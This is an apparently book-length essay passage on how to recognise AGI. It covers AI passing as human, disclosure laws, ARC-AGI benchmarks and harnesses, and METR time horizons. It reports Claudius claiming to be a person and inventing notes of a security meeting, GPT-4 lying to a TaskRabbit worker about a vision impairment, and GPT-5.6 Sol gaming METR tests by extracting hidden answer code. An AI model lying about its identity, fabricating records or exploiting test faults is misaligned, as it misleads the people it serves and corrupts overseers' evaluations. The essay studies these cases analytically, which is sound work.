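### A shopkeeper that claimed to have a body

A model can also claim to be human when nobody wants it to. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and exchanged messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

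Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that on March 31 Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another supplier and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model could not wear clothes or deliver anything, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

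It then wrote notes of a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, it had learned at the meeting that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person.

Nobody had told Claudius to pose as a human. Its instructions described it as "a digital agent", though they also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. One plausible explanation is that the model took on the role of a human shop owner because nearly all the shop owners in its training text would have been people. The false claims served no obvious purpose, so they look more like errors than deception.

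Claudius's claims to be human did not fool anyone either, because the customers knew it was an AI. A supplier who knew Claudius only by email might well have believed it was a man in a blazer, at least until no such man turned up. The episode shows that an AI can falsely claim to be human without anyone intending to deceive, but it only suggests that people would believe the claim.

An earlier case is closer to deception by the model itself. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided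 the solution. Human testers gave the model its goal and helped with parts of the task, but by OpenAI's account nobody told it to lie.

The two incidents call for different remedies. Clearer instructions or better memory might prevent a repeat of the blazer incident. A model that lies because lying helps with its task is a harder problem, since its operator may be honest and not know about the lying.

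### ELIZA and the work of the observer

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described his pattern-matching program ELIZA in a 1966 paper. The program searched each sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. One rule for that keyword split the sentence into parts, and another rearranged them into a reply, swapping "you" and "me". If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could ask what made the person think it hated them. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

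ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can act as though they know almost nothing about the world. In his example, a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats". The patient will assume that the therapist has some purpose in asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption is the patient's own. ELIZA's users likewise credited it with a purpose and a knowledge of boats that it did not have.

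The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read human understanding or feeling into a program's output. The term covers two different mistakes. A person may believe that a human is typing, or may know that it is a program and still respond as though it understood.

In 1968, the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow reported the clearest example of someone taking ELIZA for a person. Bobrow worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts that had a version of the program. One weekend an executive found a terminal connected to it and assumed Bobrow was replying from home. The replies kept turning the executive's requests into questions about himself. Eventually he telephoned Bobrow, woke him up and demanded to know why Bobrow was being so snotty.

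As far as anyone has reported, nobody meant to fool the executive. He expected a colleague at the other end of the line, which was reasonable in the 1960s. This is only an anecdote, but one real case is enough to show that people can mistake a program for a person without anyone trying to deceive them. The executive's mistake came mostly from the situation, so the program did not need to be intelligent at all.

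Weizenbaum's secretary is the usual example of a person who knew ELIZA was a program. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that she had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how readily people form an emotional bond with a machine. She may also not have wanted her employer to read what she typed, which would be reasonable even if she thought the program understood nothing.

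In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum argued that a program loses its magic once someone explains its workings in plain enough language. Ten years later he was much less confident, because he had seen people keep confiding in ELIZA and psychiatrists propose automated therapy. His evidence was a handful of stories, so it can't show how common the reaction was. But it does suggest that people can know they are using a program and still be seriously mistaken about it.

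### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed that LaMDA, a language model the company had built for conversation, was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences. Lemoine had been testing whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language, and began asking it about its rights and fears. Google reviewed his claims, rejected them, and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

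Lemoine always knew that LaMDA was a machine, and his disputed belief was about what sort of machine it was. He told the newspaper that if he had not known it was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

Lemoine's main evidence was what LaMDA said about itself, which depended heavily on how people asked. In the conversation he published, which he had edited together from several sessions, he told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. It agreed and said it was a person. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine replied that she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot he thought she wanted. He may well be right, but that undermines his own transcript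 too, because a system that adapts its self-description to the questioner would also have told Lemoine that it was a person.

LaMDA's replies also included the claim that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, though it had neither. The model produced false statements, much as Claudius did, but the interpretation was Lemoine's own. No one at Google had set out to convince him of it.

This shows that LaMDA's statements were poor evidence of whether it had experiences. It doesn't prove that LaMDA had none, since there is no accepted test for them. Sentience is also separate from AGI. A seven-year-old child has feelings but could not do most adult jobs, and a system might conceivably do all of those jobs without feeling anything. So even if Lemoine was right that LaMDA was sentient, it was not necessarily an AGI.

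### Does a more capable machine have more to hide?

ELIZA and LaMDA were weak systems by today's standards. Arguably, as AI improves, people should mistake it for a person less often unless it deceives them. A machine can give itself away by being too good at something, which is why Turing imagined one making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A system with human breadth would probably exceed people in many more ways. To seem human, it would have to hide them from anyone who talked to it for long, and that would be deception.

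The Zurich experiment partly supports this. Its replies took at least ten minutes to appear, although the models could have written them far sooner. The archived comments average fewer than 50 per account over four months, which a busy person could easily manage. The researchers may have had other reasons for this, but an account posting a long, polished argument every minute would soon have attracted attention.

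The same system also had weaknesses to hide. Its makers filtered out posts about recent events because the models might not have information about them. As models gain search tools and better memory, deceivers will have fewer such gaps to hide and more strengths. Better AI may therefore change what they have to hide without increasing the amount.

The argument also depends on the observer seeing the excess ability, which brief or routine exchanges may never reveal. The archive has 1,532 comments spread over 1,515 discussions, so most readers saw only one comment, and the median comment was 226 words long. Someone who emails a shop about a late parcel doesn't learn whether whoever replies can also prove theorems. An AI that gives a short answer to a short question is not trying to mislead the customer about its abilities.

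Even when an AI shows exceptional ability, people may not take it as a sign of a machine. The researchers estimated that the personalized replies on Reddit earned deltas at a higher rate than 99% of the human users in the comparison. No individual reader could see that rate, and someone who read one unusually good argument could reasonably credit a clever stranger. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), a study of AI-written group discussions, lists the cues its participants used to spot them. Most concerned style, such as excessive politeness, a polished or robotic tone, too much agreement and a lack of humor. A different prompt can change all of these. People can also use AI to write their own messages, so readers can infer even less from a fast, well-informed reply about who, if anyone, is behind it.

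The argument is much stronger for long relationships. A remote colleague who worked for months without sleeping, read a thousand-page contract in a minute and never forgot a detail would look strange to everyone. To make the system pass for a person, somebody would have to deliberately add working hours, delays and a few plausible lapses. The need for deception therefore depends on how much of the system people see, as well as on how capable it is. Much contact with strangers online is short enough that an operator could say nothing and let people assume they were dealing with a person.

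### Labels and disclosure laws

If people can mistake a machine for a person without anyone lying to them, a ban on lying is not enough. Operators would also have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

Dennett argued for something stricter in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for The Atlantic. He compared AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money, which harms whoever accepts a fake note and also damages trust in all money. He wanted governments to outlaw making such systems or passing them on, with severe penalties. He also proposed a hidden mark that phones and computers would detect, modeled on the pattern in banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. Gilbert worried about the same harm on a smaller scale in r/changemyview. Once members learn that 33 convincing accounts were fake, they have some reason to doubt all the others.

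California's bot law, which passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019, is much narrower. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law probably wouldn't cover an experiment in changing people's opinions that involved no sale or election. A newer California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing cases where people assume on their own that a chatbot is human. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was, even if the operator didn't mean to mislead anyone.

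The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for AI systems in general. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* advises reading this exception narrowly. That seems wise, because the executive at Bolt Beranek and Newman presumably met that description and still mistook a program for a person.

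These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amendment that July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that others can detect them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that generative systems already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to meet that requirement.

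People can break disclosure rules. The Zurich researchers knew that the forum banned undisclosed AI and used it anyway. Jaidka and Ahmed add that disclosure doesn't address how an AI makes itself credible, for example by claiming experience it does not have, and they recommend independent audits of such tactics. Their point is reasonable, although a label would have made it hard for anyone to believe the AI's claim to be a trauma counselor.

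A label would have helped in some of these cases and not in others.

| Case | What the people involved believed | What a clear label would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich accounts on Reddit | Presumably that they were debating humans | Readers would have known, and the accounts could not have passed as members |
| Executive using ELIZA | That a colleague was typing | Probably prevented the mistake |
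| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | That the customer had poor eyesight | The worker might have refused to help |
| Project Vend | That they were dealing with a model | Very little |
| Weizenbaum's secretary | That she was using a program | Very little |
| Lemoine and LaMDA | That the machine was sentient | Nothing, since he already knew it was a machine |

Labels help people who are wrong about whether they are talking to a machine, but they don't help much when people know it is a machine and are wrong about what it can do or feel.

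The question of AGI is of that second sort. A notice that the user is dealing with an AI would be accurate on both a support bot that can only track parcels and GPT-6 Astra, so even perfect labeling would not settle the disagreement about Astra.

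## ARC-AGI: a dividing line that was crossed

A test that ordinary people pass and AI systems fail might settle such disagreements. For several years the best-known candidate was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on its newest version, ARC-AGI-3. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored nearly perfectly with one of its two harnesses, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, did not call the model AGI.

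### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve new problems that nobody designed or trained it for (restated in Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Skill at one task is weak evidence of this ability, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. Someone who plays chess well after twenty games has learned more efficiently than someone who needed two thousand to reach the same level.

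This definition led Chollet to look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Difficult exams are less useful, because a model may do well on them by recalling what it has read. But if untrained people can solve a puzzle in a minute and a model trained on much of the internet can't, the model presumably lacks some ability that people have. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that we will know AGI is here when nobody can any longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

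### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, typically three, that pair an input grid with an output grid. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. The example below is invented and much easier than the real puzzles, with only one row in each grid.

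| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | red, empty, empty, empty, gray | red, red, red, red, gray |
| Demonstration 2 | empty, blue, empty, gray, empty | empty, blue, blue, gray, empty |
| Demonstration 3 | gray, empty, empty, green, empty | gray, green, green, green, empty |
| Test | empty, gray, empty, empty, yellow | ? |

After the first demonstration, the rule could be that the color fills every empty cell. But in the second, the last cell stays empty, so the color seems to spread right until it reaches gray. In the third, it spreads left. The simplest rule that fits all three is that the color spreads toward the gray cell and stops there, so the answer is empty, gray, yellow, yellow, yellow.

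Every ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule, so solving one helps little with the next. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children usually have by the age of four. They don't require language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

AI systems improved slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). During the 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, set a new record. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of thirty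 seconds. That year's winning contest entry solved 24% of them. Contest entries are complete programs written for the test, so they have no separate harness.

### Puzzles in a Turing test

In October 2025 Yarrow Bouchard and Steven Byrnes argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about what these puzzles meant for the Turing test. Bouchard, who like Dennett cared only about an unrestricted test, held that language models could not pass a rigorous version because any competent panel of judges would include ARC-AGI-2. Bouchard said people could solve nearly all of its puzzles while the best AI systems scored below 30%, but did not specify a harness. Even a judge restricted to text could use the puzzles by describing each grid square by square.

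Byrnes accepted that ARC-AGI-2 could distinguish a person from a 2025 language model. Byrnes thought that arguing over whether the models had therefore failed the Turing test was a dispute about the test's definition and not worth pursuing. Bouchard thought the definition mattered, because people who hear that a model has passed will overestimate what it can do. Neither expected language models to become AGI.

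Byrnes seems right that they no longer disagreed about the facts of the puzzles. Bouchard's concern was also reasonable, because five minutes of small talk can show very little. But the example soon became outdated. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, though it lists no harness for that score. A judge who used the puzzles today would rarely catch a leading model by its mistakes.

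Bouchard's general argument does not depend on the example. A judge in an unrestricted Turing test may ask anything, and will look for tasks that people can do and machines can't. Under Chollet's stopping rule, AGI has arrived when no such tasks are left. A machine would therefore pass the test at roughly the point where Chollet would call it AGI, provided it also hid whatever it does better than people.

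### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

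One game, which ARC Prize identifies only as cd82, has a container, some paint and a target picture in the top left corner. One key rotates the container, and another dips it in paint. After trying both, a player can infer that the container's orientation determines which side gets painted, and that the goal is probably to reproduce the picture. The player can then plan to turn the container the right way before dipping it.

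ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used recordings of Claude Opus 4.7's play to show that it made both observations within six moves but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for something more familiar, such as a simulation of falling sand.

In another game, ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves with a mistaken theory of what clicking did that happened to work there. The second level required pushing shapes and matching them to outlines, but Opus kept to its theory and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game with the standard harness. ARC Prize concludes that a model can beat a level without understanding it.

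### How ARC Prize scores the games

The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a person needed on first seeing the game. Only moves in the game count, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level that the AI finishes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needed 10 actions, an AI that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try moves blindly until something works. The human action count is roughly the median among testers who finished the level.

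Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions as a person on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15 = 15%

An AI can earn a limited bonus for beating the human figure on a level, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. Finishing three of five levels earns at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

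A low score can thus make a system look worse than it is. An AI that finished every level of every game in twice as many actions as a person would score only 25%. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

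### From below 1% to 100%

The table shows scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The later standard-harness figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | No score |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | No score |
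| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No score |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not listed) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Progress was abrupt. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's score of 7.8% scandalous for a model so capable in other ways. Less than two months later, Astra scored eight times as much with the same harness. Many reports exaggerated the jump by comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

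ARC Prize had hypothesized that efficiency would remain a dividing line, because even an AI that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. But with the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used 52% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game at all usually plays it about as efficiently as people do.

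People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses. Whether Astra learns a game as efficiently as a person therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured by the number of moves or by cost.

### What the model remembers between moves

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one move to the next. Before each move, a reasoning model usually works through the problem in private text. The standard harness discards that text after the move and keeps only the visible reply, including any notes the model put there. Astra's notes were short. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. On the next move, Astra could read its notes but not the reasoning behind them.

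The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning. It also uses compaction, which means it summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning.

OpenAI had run into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a screen takes 4,096 characters, so Sol could see at most about forty screens, while a single level can take a person fifty moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

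Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to none, which should have left little private reasoning to preserve. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, versus 35.2% with the standard harness. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the adapter handles long conversations.

With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort (17.5%). Perhaps more of its reasoning appeared in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

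### The model or the model with its harness

If "the system" means the model alone, 62.7% is the better measure of Astra. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions and decide for itself what to write down.

There is good reason to be suspicious of elaborate harnesses, because people can put their own solutions into them. Researchers at Duke University built one with knowledge of three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another game Opus scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over reliably to new games.

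A harness can even account for most of a score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games using the official harness and 95% using theirs. The 95% is somewhat inflated because the team used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games with scores below 80 and kept the better result.

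The effect also appears outside games. A harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, though the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

If "the system" means the model with its harness, 99.9% is the better measure. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, and nobody would test their ability to learn by taking it away. Any developer can use the adapter's features, and OpenAI uses them in its own products, so they are not specific to ARC-AGI-3. TNW objects that an assembled system earned the score while OpenAI sells a model. That is a fair warning for developers who buy the bare model, but it applies less to people who use the model through ChatGPT.

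Chollet's position falls between the two. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. This seems a sensible line, because memory helps with almost any task, while a hint about paint containers helps with only one. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% counts. The 62.7% measures only how well Astra plays when it has to choose what to write down.

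The boundary between model and harness is also likely to move. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas to end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning did. Researchers first added it to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize described Astra as a step change in what leading models can do but declined to call it AGI, even as OpenAI was announcing an "AGI era". Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules under which the same action always has the same effect, whereas real-world problems are often open-ended.

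This conclusion is reasonable because failing a marker of this kind is more informative than passing it. The scores below 1% were good evidence that models lacked something many people have, although the harness caused part of the failure. The later scores show that leading models can explore an unfamiliar game, infer its goal and carry out a plan, but not that they can do the same in a job that lasts for months and has no clear win condition.

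Language models that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though developers had made them far larger since 2019. ARC Prize argues that the jump in scores with o1 and o3 showed a new ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. On this account, ARC-AGI-1 separated two kinds of language model, rather than language models from AGI.

### Training for the test

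A high score is less impressive if the system has practiced on similar tasks. Chollet and colleagues think this happened, intentionally or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Software can check the answers, so a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would still be new to the model, but not very different from those it had practiced on.

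Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colors. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC-AGI material, though Chollet and colleagues can't say how much this helped.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge argued in July that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant if a developer reached it by training on games of the same type. That goes too far, since people also draw on past experience when they meet a new game, and the private games still require working out unfamiliar rules. But the objection has some force under Chollet's definition, because efficient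 learning means achieving a lot with little experience, and the ARC-AGI-3 score counts a model's moves in the game but not its earlier training.

If training counts too, the line may not have been crossed. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, without a language model, and it solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Vakde thinks systems restricted to so little data still have room to improve on the benchmark. Leading language models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but only after training on far more text than any person could read.

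### Is replacing the test moving the goalposts?

ARC Prize's record can look like moving the goalposts, or changing a standard after someone has met it. Anyone who expected ARC-AGI-1 to settle the matter has since seen ARC Prize release ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and a fourth version is coming soon. If every test is judged to be the wrong one after AI passes it, no result could ever count as AGI.

The timing is evidence against this charge. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced o3's success on the first test and already described ARC-AGI-2 as the next one. ARC Prize held a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when AI systems still failed most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Chollet's definition has stayed much the same since 2019, and each test samples what that definition covers, so replacing a test that has become too easy does not change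 the standard.

Chollet's stopping rule also helps, because it describes a result that would count as AGI, but it is not very precise. If test designers can't think of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI, there may be none left, or they may not have looked hard enough. Bouchard, Byrnes and Chollet could easily disagree about when to stop looking.

ARC Prize released its 2026 contest results on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%; the previous year's winner scored 24%. All the winning programs are open source and run offline, so large companies are not alone in having crossed this line. The best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%, and that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

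ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas rather than just applying known ones. The accusation of moving the goalposts could be fairer for this version than for earlier ones. Untrained people could do the tasks in the first three versions, but most people seldom invent anything new, let alone on request. If ordinary testers can pass ARC-AGI-4, it will be consistent with Chollet's rule. If they can't, an AI that fails it may still have human-level ability, and the test will measure something beyond what most definitions of AGI require.

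## Reliability as a marker: METR's time horizons and Humanity's First Exam

ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test AI near the top of its range. Another proposal is to test it near the bottom, on the theory that a system's worst performance reveals more about its general intelligence than its best does. When a firm hires an accountant, it assumes that the accountant can also read a calendar and copy a number correctly. That assumption is usually safe with people but much less safe with AI, because a model that proves a new theorem may then miscount the mugs in a photograph.

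Two sets of measurements are relevant to this proposal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026, measures how consistently models get easy questions right.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has collected more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results software can check. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of these tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one hour and four hours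 average to two hours. METR then runs the AI six times on each task.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the AI's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten hours to twenty. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

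horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ β)

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

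This matters for the proposal because a time horizon reflects both the range of tasks a model can do and how consistently it does them. A model that always solved the same half of the two-hour tasks would have roughly the same horizon as one that solved each of them half the time. The first would be much easier to work with, since users could learn which tasks to give it.

### The latest estimates

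In September 2026, the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures probably belong to an older model. METR's list of estimates as of May 2026 predates Astra, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February.

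METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), are also considerably higher. The November 20 report uses a new set of tasks. METR had warned in May that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

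The new set also includes tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Any single horizon is quite uncertain. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons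 by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

Cheating makes the estimates even harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. A model that cheats may well be able to do the task honestly, but users can't rely on it to do so, and the time horizon doesn't measure that kind of unreliability separately.

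### From 50% to 99%

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Huxiu's figures are doubtful for Astra, but they illustrate what happens when the standard rises. Twelve hours is about 10.3 times 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings, and ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) is 1.39. The slope β is therefore 1.39 ÷ 3.36, or about 0.41. Putting that slope into the formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Required success rate | Horizon |
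|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds |

On these numbers, a model that completes half of all jobs that take a person a day and a half would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. The last row gives good reason to doubt this comparison, because nobody can even read a task in 0.4 seconds.

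The 99% figure is very sensitive to small differences in the data. If the 80% horizon were two hours instead of 70 minutes, the 99% horizon would be nearly two minutes, about six times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter more, because even a perfect system would score only 99% if a fault made one task in a hundred impossible.

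The shape of the curve is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and roughly follows the usual assumption elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An extrapolation from 70 minutes down to 20 seconds includes this nearly flat range, where shortening a task hardly improves the chance of success.

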